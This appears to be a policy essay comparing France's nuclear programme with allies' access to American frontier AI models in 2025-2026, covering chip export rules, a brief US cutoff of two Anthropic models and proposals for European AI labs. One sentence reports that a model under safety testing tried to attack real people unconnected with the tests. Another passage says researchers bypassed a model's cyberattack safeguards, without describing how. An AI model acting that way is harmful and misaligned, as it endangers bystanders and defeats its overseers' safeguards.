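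Exclusion alone was therefore not enough to produce a bomb. The United States also refused weapon designs to West Germany and Italy, and neither built one, because West Germany depended on American protection and Italy had made little progress alone. By 1958 France had reactors, a test site under construction and officials determined to finish the work, and no treaty prohibited it from building a bomb. Refusing to help France could still delay its bomb and raise the cost, but could no longer prevent it.

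## Which AI capabilities has the United States withheld from allies, and how have they responded?

American officials now make similar decisions about how much artificial intelligence (AI) to share with allies. In January 2025 they limited the number of AI chips some allies could buy, but a new administration dropped the limits before companies had to comply. In June 2026 officials barred all foreigners, allied or not, from two of the world's most capable AI models, then lifted the ban less than three weeks later. Some writers in allied countries have since proposed that allies spend hundreds of billions on their own models, but allied governments have spent far less.

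### Chips and models

The United States can withhold either the chips that AI runs on or access to the finished models. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable at the time, requires tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months in data centres. Most of these chips come from the American company Nvidia.

Training produces a model's weights, billions of numbers that anyone with enough chips can use to run a copy. The leading American companies keep their weights on their own servers, and customers use the models over the internet.

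A ban on chips works slowly because a country keeps the chips it already has and mainly loses the ability to add more. A company can withdraw access to a model within hours, even from a customer who has built a business on it. Neither measure can recall open-weight models, whose developers have published the weights for anyone to download, and many of the best of these are Chinese.

Allies also care about when they get access. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes between governments that want to examine a model before its release, independent evaluators, and security teams that use it to find flaws in their own software. A country can therefore have the same models on sale as the United States and still be behind if its government and security teams get them later.

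### The AI Diffusion Rule, January to May 2025

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. The Commerce Department sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and eighteen allies and partners were in the top tier and could buy advanced chips with few restrictions. The bottom tier, which could buy almost none, included China, Russia and about twenty other countries under American arms embargoes. Every other country was in the middle tier, with a basic limit of about 50,000 advanced chips each up to 2027, though governments and approved companies could apply for more.

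The rule placed both France and Britain in the top tier, so this time Washington did not favor one over the other. But it split the European Union. It put ten members in the top tier, including Germany, Italy, Spain and the Netherlands, and left out seventeen, including Poland, Portugal, Greece, Austria and the Baltic states. Fourteen of the excluded countries were NATO members, while Ireland, which is not, was in the top tier. Two European commissioners protested that the whole EU should be able to buy American chips without limits.

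The rule also restricted exporting the weights of the most powerful closed models. It did not cover using a model over the internet, which became important in 2026.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it, arguing in part that the rule insulted dozens of friendly countries by giving them second-tier status. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, still refers to a "non-enforcement policy", which suggests that officials had stopped applying the rule without formally repealing it. Poland and the others never faced the limits, and the older chip controls that remained were aimed mainly at China.

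### Claude Mythos Preview, April to June 2026

In early April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Anthropic judged it too dangerous for general release because attackers could use the same ability. The company instead gave about 50 organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software first.

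Anthropic chose the partners, and at first they were American. Kerry, a former acting US commerce secretary, writes in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* (2026) that he heard foreign diplomats complain about this. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company did not name the countries, but Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* cites a Financial Times report that France, Germany, Italy and Japan were among them. Around the same time, after weeks of negotiation, Anthropic offered the EU access.

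On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners.

### The order of 12 June

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it to suspend access to both models for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. As Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

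*Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some of the first Glasswing partners, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept access to the older Mythos Preview after the cutoff. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lost its access.

Britain asked for an exemption that weekend. A source close to President Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. G7 leaders, meeting that week at Évian in France, discussed a plan to give selected "trusted partners" access to advanced American models, three diplomats told Reuters in *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies*. The leaders reached no agreement.

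On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners and their foreign employees. More than 100 companies and institutions qualified, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026). Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that all of them were American. For a few days, the United States therefore favored its own organizations over those of all its allies.

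The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic put Fable 5 back on sale worldwide the next day. It was still working with the government to decide which foreign partners could have Mythos 5.

### The security reason

The government acted after hearing that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies its compute, had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, said the method made a cyber weapon usable. According to Sacks, as summarised in Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), officials first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and used export controls only when the company refused.

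Anthropic described something much less serious. It said the researchers had prompted the model to identify several software flaws, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tested other models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, and found that all of them could write the same demonstration. If so, attackers could still get the capability the order withheld by downloading a free model.

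Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but more than 80 cybersecurity leaders, at companies including Nvidia and Adobe, shared its doubts and signed a letter against the ban. The government ended the ban after Anthropic trained a new filter that, by the company's figures, blocked the reported method more than 99 per cent of the time. This suggests that officials were at least partly concerned about the flaw itself.

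Some observers thought the government was mainly punishing Anthropic. The Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk" in March, after it refused to allow every lawful military use of its models, and Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth welcomed the June order as vindication. But OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models that month to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Officials were evidently worried about more than one company, though they used a legal order only against Anthropic.

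American policy on AI models also fit poorly with its policy on chips. In *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026), Kahn quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump official, who found it absurd that an administration that favoured selling advanced chips to China would ban Britain from using American models.

### Was the order legal?

Lutnick cited two powers. One lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on new technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when a product might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. He used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally needs.

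Lawyers doubted that using a model over the internet is an export. Anthropic's weights never left its servers, and customers received only the model's answers. Mayer Brown points to three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the Commerce Department said that using software remotely is not an export if the customer does not receive the underlying technology or source code. The House of Representatives had also passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power.

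Another problem with the second power was that it is directed at particular countries, and Mayer Brown found no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its authority.

Rozenshtein, a law professor writing three days after the order, was somewhat more sympathetic to the government. He thought it had a plausible case, stronger for the weights than for ordinary use, and he wanted Congress to write a proper licensing law. The department lifted the controls within three weeks, so allies still do not know whether a later administration could lawfully do the same.

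### Did Britain do better than France?

Britain had better access than France to American AI models for part of 2026, mainly because of its AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. In April the institute published an evaluation of Mythos Preview, the first model to complete the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a computer network, which it did in three of ten attempts. Crowdfund Insider's *UK Government in Discussions with Anthropic for Limited Access to Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that Britain was negotiating supervised access for its banks, which would make it the only country outside the United States with such an arrangement. The institute also helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the model's release.

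| Stage in 2026 | Britain | France and the EU |
|---|---|---|
| April | AISI tests Mythos Preview | Outside the first group of partners |
| 2 June | AISI already has access | French organisations reportedly join Glasswing, and the EU receives an offer |
| 12 June | Loses Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and fails to get an exemption | Lose Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 26 June | Not among the trusted partners | Not among the trusted partners |
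| July | Fable 5 returns, and AISI tests Mythos 5 | Fable 5 returns, but ENISA is still waiting for Mythos 5 |
| September | AISI does not get Mythos 5.1 before release | ENISA gets Mythos 5 but not Mythos 5.1 |

AISI was using Mythos 5 by July, since *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident during testing that month in which the model tried to attack real people unconnected with the tests. ENISA did not start testing Mythos 5 until 10 September, a delay reported in Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). Because ENISA is an EU agency, its wait does not show what access French companies or the French government had.

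Britain's lead came from Anthropic's choices and the institute's skills. The US government gave Britain no preference, and on 12 June it treated Britain exactly like France and China. In 1958, by contrast, Congress changed the law with Britain in mind.

Even the institute's lead has become less certain. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the institute could not test Mythos 5.1 before Anthropic launched it on 1 September, although comparable American organisations received it. The Financial Times called this a first for a major model, and British officials feared that American companies were becoming protectionist. Anthropic gave no public explanation. Only days earlier, OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before release, so this may have been a one-off decision by Anthropic.

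### Access in late 2026

By late 2026 allies could buy the most capable general models without special approval. Anthropic sells Fable 5.2, the successor to the model in the June order, to individuals and businesses. It still reserves the less restricted Mythos line for vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported of the September versions.

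An executive order of 2 June asks companies to voluntarily submit their most advanced models to the American government for up to 30 days of testing before general release. RUSI objects that officials use a classified threshold, which allies cannot see, to decide which models the order covers. The EU's AI Office can also demand access to models, but under a published law.

Models therefore have no public country tiers like those the Diffusion Rule set for chips. An ally's access to the most sensitive models seems to depend on the company's vetting and its talks with Washington. This is more flexible than a tier, but an ally that loses access has no published rule to appeal to.

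### The proposals

The order alarmed allied governments. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney said nobody had done anything wrong, but that allies would be at fault if they did not "build out and diversify", according to Fortune's *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI* (2026). EU technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen called it "another wake-up call". Many governments had wanted more independence in AI well before June. Kerry counts 46 countries putting public money into about 135 national AI projects in 2026.

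The most ambitious French proposal is the Prométhée plan, which Tristan Claret-Trentelivres, Raphaël Doan and two co-authors published in the journal Le Grand Continent on 8 July 2026. It is a private proposal, not government policy. In *Le prix de l'indépendance à l'âge de l'IA* (September 2026), they put the cost of bringing France into the AI race at €620 billion over three years, most of it private capital from French savers and foreign investors. They call the plan entirely realistic, but it would take about €207 billion a year, or roughly 7 per cent of France's GDP, and investors would have to invest before the new laboratory had a competitive model to sell.

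Anton Leicht, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks no single country could do it. In *The Moonshot* (2026), written just after the order, he outlines a joint laboratory for the EU, Canada and Australia, with an open invitation to Britain, Japan and South Korea. He doubts those three would reliably join, because they depend on the United States for security or might prefer a deal of their own. He gives a rough cost estimate of $500 billion over four years.

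| Item | Leicht's estimate (billion dollars) |
|---|---|
| About 3 million chips and the data centres for them | 275–300 |
| Payments to keep voters and industries on side | 80 |
| Staff, including the cost of hiring from American companies | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Renting or taking over compute at the start | 25 |
| Electricity and grid improvements | 13 |
| Foreign AI agents to help with the research | 3 |

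The largest item is also the weakest part of the plan, because the chips would have to come from Nvidia and the United States could refuse to sell them. Leicht proposes that the coalition respond by threatening to withhold things that Nvidia's own suppliers need, above all the Dutch machines that print the most advanced chips. He admits this is very risky. The laboratory would also need American AI agents to write its code until it had its own, and Anthropic already restricts the use of its best models for building rival ones. Leicht thinks the laboratory might have a frontier model about two years after its launch if all went well.

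Leicht does not expect any of this to happen. He wrote the essay partly to show what independence would require, and he would prefer that allies negotiate for access.

Ward-Jackson and McBride had proposed a much cheaper option a month before the order, in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy* (2026). They call it "AI latency", by analogy with countries such as Japan that have no nuclear weapons but could build them fairly quickly. Europe would keep using American models in normal times, while maintaining the means to produce a good-enough model of its own if it lost access.

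They list five requirements. A permanent public laboratory would adapt open-weight models, as Singapore's SEA-LION programme does. Participating countries would share data and compute, and retain people who understand every stage of building a model. Governments would practise switching between suppliers. They would also agree beforehand on what counts as an emergency, to avoid arguing about it during the first weeks of one.

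Leicht objects to any plan for a second-best model. If Washington withholds the best models and they really are decisive, a model some months behind will not protect anyone. If Washington keeps selling them, allies are better off buying. This is a good argument against spending tens of billions on a model that will always be second-best. It is less convincing against latency because it does not cover temporary cutoffs, and the only cutoff so far was temporary. A hospital that loses its model for three weeks needs a working replacement, even if it is not the best. In June, most users could get one by using another American model, so being able to switch suppliers would have helped them more than a European laboratory. Latency would matter more if Washington cut off every American company's models at once.

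Latency also depends on open-weight models that others release. SEA-LION builds on LLaMA, from the American company Meta, and Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Either company can stop publishing new versions, though it cannot take back those it has already published.

### What France and the EU have funded

France put about €2.5 billion of public money into its national AI strategy between 2018 and 2025. The Prométhée plan would cost nearly 250 times as much. In February 2025 President Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI, but almost all of it was private money for data centres, with much coming from the United Arab Emirates and the Canadian investor Brookfield. Data centres on French soil are useful to France, but their owners decide who uses them.

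The European Commission announced InvestAI the same month, with a target of €200 billion. This too was mostly money it hoped to attract from private investors. It included a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", very large data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. The EU and its members also planned to spend about €10 billion from 2021 to 2027 on supercomputers and the centres that help companies use them for AI. Leicht singles out the gigafactories as a good idea that the Commission weakened. Even at full size, five of them would hold about half a million chips, a sixth of what he thinks a frontier laboratory needs.

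Nearly all this equipment uses American chips. JUPITER, Europe's most powerful supercomputer when it opened in Germany in 2025, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips. Mistral, the leading French AI company, announced a data centre near Paris in 2025 with 18,000 more. The next large French machine, Alice Recoque, will run at a CEA site on chips from AMD, another American company. France has therefore paid for more independence in models than in chips, much as the Plan Calcul produced a French computer company that sold computers of American design.

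Britain had set up a £500 million fund for its own AI developers before the order. RUSI reports that a group of companies including BAE Systems and Thales UK has since announced plans for a "fully sovereign" British frontier model. The European Commission has proposed a law to expand Europe's data centres. None of these efforts involves sums close to those in Leicht's table.

### The case for a modest response

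Allies have reasons not to overreact to the June cutoff. It lasted less than three weeks and covered two models released three days before it began. Anthropic's older models and its competitors' models stayed available, so few users can have suffered lasting harm.

The restriction was not aimed at allies. Leicht writes that American officials chose export controls because they were the strongest tool available at short notice, and barely considered the effect abroad. Trump then lifted the restriction for everyone instead of exempting particular countries, as The Next Web reported insiders had expected.

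The United States also wants to sell its AI abroad, and the Trump administration has a programme to export everything from chips to models. Customers who fear another cutoff will look elsewhere. Kerry saw something similar in 2013, when Edward Snowden's revelations about American surveillance hurt American technology companies in Europe, and the Obama administration eventually changed its rules. Allies therefore have some bargaining power, and using it costs much less than building a laboratory. A paper from the University of Surrey recommends that they negotiate guarantees of access through agreements between governments, not commercial contracts, and invest only in what a mid-sized country can afford.

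But being cut off by accident is not very reassuring, because a government can try to settle a quarrel about its own conduct but can do little about one between an American company and the Pentagon. Britain could not get an exemption despite its close ties with Washington and an institute that Anthropic valued. Leicht himself doubts that any agreement would bind the current administration. The Americans-only release of 26 June is also harder to dismiss as an accident, because by then officials had had two weeks to think about allies and left them out.

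An access agreement would still be worth having because it would at least make officials consider allies before acting. An ally would be safer if it could also switch to another model for a few weeks, which would require some planning and a modest amount of compute but cost far less than €620 billion.

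## Does the French case predict what allies will do about AI?

The French case probably predicts only part of what allies will do about AI. Allies that Washington ranks or cuts off are likely to resent it, as France did, and to spend something on alternatives. But few are in the position France was in in 1958, when it had its own uranium, a half-finished programme and officials determined to complete it. Most would need American chips to build a rival to American models.

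Ward-Jackson and McBride have already drawn on nuclear history, but they take Japan as their model, not France. Japan's large civilian nuclear industry and stock of separated plutonium give it the kind of reserve capacity they want Europe to have in AI.

Other writers use different comparisons. In *Programmable Sovereignty*, García-Herrero and Dutta (2026) argue that dependence on AI is worse than dependence on the dollar. A government can move its trade contracts into another currency fairly cheaply, but it cannot quickly replace the models, cloud services and chips behind its hospitals, courts and tax offices. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) compares AI to American arms exports, in which allies have sometimes received very good equipment but not the best.

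These comparisons fit ordinary trade in AI better than the nuclear one does, because the United States wants to sell AI and never wanted to sell bomb designs. The French case is more useful for judging what happens when an ally no longer wants to be a customer. It also suggests a risk in the Japanese model that Ward-Jackson and McBride do not discuss. France also had a reserve capacity for several years before 1958, and its officials used that time to make a bomb easier to approve. A European laboratory founded as insurance could grow in the same way.

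### Ranks among allies

The 1958 amendment placed Britain above France, whereas the American order of June 2026 shut out all foreigners and so did not rank allies. Defense Brief's *Shifting the Narrative* points out that the order treated even Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, America's closest intelligence partners, like Russia and Iran. The chip tiers of January 2025 were closer to the 1958 law, but Washington dropped them before they took effect.

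The United States may still rank its allies by their access to AI. According to an article in Chicago Policy Review, Japan, Britain, Australia and a few European states would bargain for better American models and shorter delays, while other partners would get more restricted versions of the same systems, which Washington could withdraw at shorter notice. The article argues that these differences would reflect how far Washington trusts its allies and also affect how far they trust the United States. The French record supports this, since France resented its lower rank even when it could manage without American help.

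Ranking allies can also divide those that might otherwise build something together. *Rapport général* (Pellenc and Coudé du Foresto, 1969), a French Senate budget report, noted that some influential members of Congress now saw the value of a Franco-British nuclear agreement, but that the McMahon Act stood in the way. Chicago Policy Review calls for favoured allies to accept limits on passing AI technology to others, which could have a similar effect. If Britain had privileged access to American models, it would have less reason to join a European laboratory and less freedom to contribute to it.

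An ally's resentment is a poor guide to how much it will spend, though. Four days after the June order, the French prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced another €655 million for AI. Modern Ghana's *France powers ahead in AI development, with more funding, public service tools* (2026) reports that he did not want France to depend on the goodwill of partners who could cut off access. France also plans to change a supplier, which is far easier than building a frontier model. Lecornu said that the domestic intelligence service would replace the American data-analysis company Palantir with a French one, ChapsVision, according to Xinhua's *Le gouvernement français annonce 655 millions d'euros supplémentaires pour l'IA* (2026).

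Later that month the European Union moved closer to Washington by joining Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains, although France had at first opposed the idea (Brookings, *Middle power AI agency*, 2026). Even strong critics of the United States do not recommend full independence. In *Pour une souveraineté technologique sélective* (2026), the legal scholar Anu Bradford treats the order as further proof that Washington is unreliable, but also calls total technological sovereignty an illusion.

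France also had stronger motives for building its bomb than the desire for rank. They included fear for its survival, which the Robert Schuman Foundation's *French nuclear deterrence and Europe* traces to two world wars, Suez and doubts about American protection. Allies worry about how AI will affect their economies and public services, but for the most part they do not yet see it as a matter of survival. If AI came to decide wars, they would have more reason to follow the French example.

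### Access that Washington can withdraw

Under the Multilateral Force, allies would have helped pay for and crew ships whose missiles they could not fire without American consent. A government that uses an American model over the internet is in a similar position, because it pays for a service the supplier can cut off.

An ally that relies on a foreign AI model is worse off in one respect. The American veto over the fleet would have mattered only in a nuclear war, whereas a hospital may need its AI model every hour. The supplier also has powers beyond a veto. Chicago Policy Review observes that a fighter aircraft is largely fixed once delivered, but the company running a model can monitor it, weaken it or switch it off. The nearest equivalent to Britain's Polaris missiles would be a copy of the model's weights in the ally's own data centre.

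De Gaulle refused to join the Multilateral Force, a proposed NATO nuclear fleet that Adenauer welcomed, but he accepted American custody of the warheads that French units in Germany trained with. Allies will therefore probably accept revocable access to AI for most purposes and refuse it for the few they consider vital. The French intelligence service's choice of ChapsVision, a French company, fits this pattern.

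Washington also has more room to compromise than it had in the 1960s. It could hardly give up its veto over missiles that might start a war that destroyed American cities, but a foreign hospital's use of an AI model carries no such risk. Chicago Policy Review proposes that Washington tell allies what determines their level of access, when it can restrict that access, and what protects them from sudden withdrawal. Most allies would value such a promise more than de Gaulle, who wanted a veto, valued Eisenhower's promise of consultation.

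### A reward for building

An incentive like the one created by the "substantial progress" test of 1958 could develop informally in AI, though no AI rule resembles that test. Britain's AI Security Institute gained early access to American models partly because it was good at testing them. García-Herrero and Dutta argue that a coalition with even a modest shared supply of compute could survive a cutoff and negotiate the return of access. An ally might therefore fund a laboratory to get better terms from the American ones, even if it never expects its own to match them.

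The French case is a weak precedent for an ally that builds its own AI in order to earn access. Two nuclear tests did not qualify France for help, and American advice on its missiles came only in 1971. An ally that takes this approach may wait a long time for access.

American policy could discourage allies from building their own AI. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August 2026, saying that countries cannot take part in both Pax Silica and "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. The likely target was a new Chinese-led AI organisation, and Reuters could not determine whether the department would send the letter. But Brookings notes that the wording is broad enough to cover joint projects unrelated to China. If Washington applied it to a European laboratory, allies would risk their access by building, the reverse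 of the incentive in 1958.

### Uranium and chips

The most serious objection to the comparison is that France had its own uranium, but no ally makes advanced AI chips that can replace Nvidia's.

The contrast was a little less sharp by the 1960s, when France was looking for uranium abroad. Pellenc and Coudé du Foresto (1967) report in *Rapport général* that an American veto had kept France from buying it in Canada, so France turned to Niger and, above all, South Africa. France could therefore find sellers outside North America, whereas the main alternative to Nvidia is AMD, which is also American.

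Japan faces the same difficulty. Its Noetra project, which develops AI for robots and industry with money from 44 companies and organisations, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, according to Brookings. Europe has only about 5 per cent of the world's AI compute, the Centre for Future Generations estimates.

Allies have bargaining power that France lacked in 1958. Leicht would have them threaten to withhold the Dutch machines, and American chip companies also need optics, materials and memory chips from Europe, Japan and South Korea. Brookings advises against such threats because they would provoke the confrontation that allies want to avoid, but it sees the mutual dependence as a reason for both sides to hold back.

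Brookings also suggests that allies buy chips together and keep a reserve. France did something similar with its American tankers, which Washington could not recall after delivery. A reserve would keep essential services running for a few years, until the chips became outdated. It would not be enough for a frontier laboratory, which constantly needs new chips. Allies could therefore maintain a modest fallback despite their dependence on chips, but they would need at least American tolerance for a frontier model.

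### Is a second-best model any use?

Gallois argued that a small nuclear force could deter a much larger one, which Fried, writing for the Hudson Institute, calls "deterrence of the strong by the weak". A bomb can destroy a city even if the enemy has better bombs, but an AI model often has to be better than the adversary's, for example when a bank uses it to find software flaws before attackers with a newer model do.

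Leicht adds that staying only a few months behind the leaders may become harder. Companies that follow them learn a good deal by using the best public models and by training their own models on the answers, a method called distillation. If the United States kept its best models private, followers could not copy them or see what they were trying to match. The gap would also grow because the leading laboratories would use their own AI agents to speed up their research.

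The French force aged too. In 1967, three years after the first Mirage IVs went on alert, the Senate report already described the bomber as little more than a tactical weapon, partly because the concerns now included China, which the bomber could not reach, and new missile defences. In the report's view, only submarines could still be justified, and only barely. The bomb therefore took several purchases, with France paying for bombers, silo missiles and submarines within about ten years.

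The difference is mainly speed, which matters more for some uses than others. A model from 2026 will still be able to translate documents or summarise medical records in 2030, so Ward-Jackson and McBride's "good enough" model could keep hospitals and tax offices working after a cutoff. Leicht's objection is hard to answer for cyber defence and much military work, where the opponent's model matters.

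### Paying customers and free models

AI companies, unlike the makers of the French bomb, have to win customers all over the world, and the leading ones are very well funded. Brookings cites private AI investment of nearly $286 billion in the United States in 2025, and expects five American technology companies to spend more than $700 billion on capital investment in 2026, much of it for AI. A state laboratory with few outside customers would need subsidies every year, as the company at the centre of the Plan Calcul did.

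Brookings proposes concentrating on power grids, railways, hospitals, ports and defence, where the buyer may care more about who controls a system than about its price. Governments could promise to buy from allied suppliers, which would give those suppliers some of the security that the CEA had. This market is much smaller than the one that funds American models.

A state programme can also harm the companies around it. In 1967 the military was taking nearly all of Pierrelatte's enriched uranium. The Senate report criticised this for forcing France's electricity company to use natural-uranium reactors, which most other countries were abandoning. It also raised concerns about how many scarce researchers the armed forces and their suppliers were absorbing. A national AI laboratory could take engineers and chips away from French companies in the same way. Ward-Jackson and McBride expect their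 plan to do less of this, because people who adapt existing models can do useful commercial work in normal times.

Open-weight models are probably the best reason to doubt that allies will behave as France did. An ally that loses access to American models can download a Chinese one the same day, whereas nobody offered France a working warhead for free. According to Brookings, these cheap, near-frontier models weaken the commercial case for building another general-purpose model.

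But they are not a complete substitute. Chicago Policy Review warns that turning to Chinese AI would create a deeper dependence than dependence on American AI. The warning is more convincing for Chinese cloud services than for downloaded models, which allies can run on their own computers and Beijing cannot switch off.

### How large a burden?

The French nuclear effort was largest under the second programme law, which ran from 1965 to 1970. A Sénat report on the bill lists 27.4 billion francs for the strategic nuclear force over the six years, or about 4.6 billion a year.

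According to the Senate's later reports, the 1967 defence budget was 23.55 billion francs, or 4.37 per cent of gross national product (GNP), which implies a GNP of about 539 billion. Planned annual nuclear spending was therefore about 0.85 per cent of 1967 GNP. By late 1969, missiles were 3.2 billion francs above the law's forecasts and submarines 1.8 billion. Adding these overruns brings the average to about 5.4 billion francs a year, or 1 per cent of 1967 GNP.

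Chemins de mémoire (2020), a French government history site, says the nuclear force took half of military spending in the 1960s. The force did take half of the equipment spending covered by the law, but it took less than a fifth of the 145 to 150 billion francs that the minister expected the armed forces to cost over the six years, so the site's figure cannot refer to the whole defence budget. Even half of all equipment spending in 1967 would have been only 1.1 per cent of national income, so 1 per cent is a reasonable figure for the force's peak share, though some related costs may have been in civilian budgets.

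The Prométhée plan's €620 billion, spread over three years, comes to about €207 billion a year. That is about 7 per cent of France's 2024 GDP, which INSEE, the national statistics office, put at about €2.9 trillion.

| Effort | Cost per year | Share of national income | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| French nuclear force, 1965–1970 | 4.6–5.4 billion francs | 0.85–1% | French state |
| Prométhée plan | €207 billion | 7% | Private investors |
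| Leicht's joint laboratory | $125 billion | About 0.5%, shared by the EU, Canada and Australia | Governments |
| French AI strategy, 2018–2025 | €0.3 billion | 0.01% | French state |

Relative to the economy, the Prométhée plan is thus about seven times as large as the nuclear programme, and larger than the whole French defence budget was in 1967. But taxpayers paid for the bomb without expecting a financial return, whereas Claret-Trentelivres and his co-authors rely on private investors, who would expect a profit and could refuse to take part.

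President Macron has persuaded the Japanese company SoftBank to invest as much as €75 billion in French projects, according to Energy Connects' *Macron’s G7 Legacy Hangs on Fickle AI Funding and Data Centers* (2026). Even if all of it went to Prométhée, it would cover only an eighth of the cost. In Atlantico's *Compétition mondiale sur l’IA, la France dans un corner auto-infligé* (2026), the economist Julien Pillot doubts that France can find the money and expects American companies to capture much of the value.

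A public AI effort as large as the nuclear one would now cost France about €29 billion a year, far more than it spends on AI. De Gaulle's governments could find the money largely because the war in Algeria had ended and they were willing to delay the army's tanks. Defence spending even fell, from 4.6 per cent of national income in 1964 to 3.4 per cent in 1970. France has no comparable saving available now.

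Leicht's estimate shows that the cost looks more manageable when countries share it, and governments have begun to do so on a smaller scale. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven very large AI data centres, with up to €10 billion of public money. On 2 December France, Germany, Italy, Poland, the Netherlands, Finland and Luxembourg launched the European Future AI Initiative with the Commission. According to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), it will combine public compute with private investment in one laboratory. The initiative is more like the enrichment plant that France, West Germany and Italy agreed to share in April 1958 than the *force de frappe*. De Gaulle ended the enrichment project within weeks of taking office, so a joint laboratory may also depend on who wins the next elections.

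### What could Washington do?

The United States tried or considered four policies towards its allies' nuclear ambitions, and each has a possible equivalent in AI. Most published proposals address what the allies should do, so the drawbacks for the supplier must be inferred largely from the nuclear record.

Full sharing, as with Britain, would mean giving trusted allies the best models when Americans get them, or even giving them copies of the weights. This would remove much of their reason to build their own models, as sharing did with Britain's long-range missile. But sharing the weights would be dangerous because a thief could remove the safeguards and would need only chips to run the model, whereas using a stolen warhead design also required plutonium or uranium.

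Sharing access over the internet is much safer, though giving everyone access at once would also help attackers. According to an article on the Italian policy site Astrid, developers have therefore let cyber defenders use the most capable models first. Washington could include allied defenders in that group at little extra risk, but helping one ally would still give the next a reason to ask, the same problem Rusk had in 1962.

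Pooled control, as in the Multilateral Force, would let allies help pay for and govern a shared system while Washington kept a veto. It would not create another independent developer, so the risk of proliferation is low. Several governments could test the same model, but if they all had to agree before withdrawing a dangerous one, they might act too slowly. The larger problem is that allies who want control would reject an American veto, as France did. NATO's Nuclear Planning Group lasted longer than the Multilateral Force because it offered consultation without any pretence of shared control. The access agreement proposed in Chicago Policy Review is closer to that group, and would require allies to meet common security standards and report incidents.

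Denial is the least burdensome policy for the supplier at first, and control of chips makes it more effective than it was against France. But the supplier loses influence over what the excluded country does. France had made no promise to Washington about its own technology and was free to help Israel build a reactor, though exclusion was not its main reason for doing so. An excluded AI laboratory would also be free to publish its models' weights, which would spread much further than reactor technology did.

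Withholding knowledge from an ally can also make accidents more likely. American advice on underground testing, which McCone refused to give in 1960, might have prevented the French tunnel failure of 1962. An ally that builds advanced AI models without American advice on how to test and secure them could also have accidents.

Helping an ally late and quietly, as Nixon did with France, avoids appearing to reward its defiance. But by the time the talks on weapon safety began in 1972, French crews had been handling nuclear weapons for eight years, and France had already paid for its own plants and missiles. Such help also makes another arsenal, or another AI laboratory, more capable. Secrecy keeps other allies from asking for the same treatment, but it also prevents Congress from judging the risks.

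AI changes too quickly for a delay of that length to make much sense. Washington could offer help with safety from the start, such as methods for protecting model weights and testing for dangerous abilities, while withholding what makes its models more capable. This separation would be hard to maintain, as it was with the "negative guidance" of the 1970s, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful.
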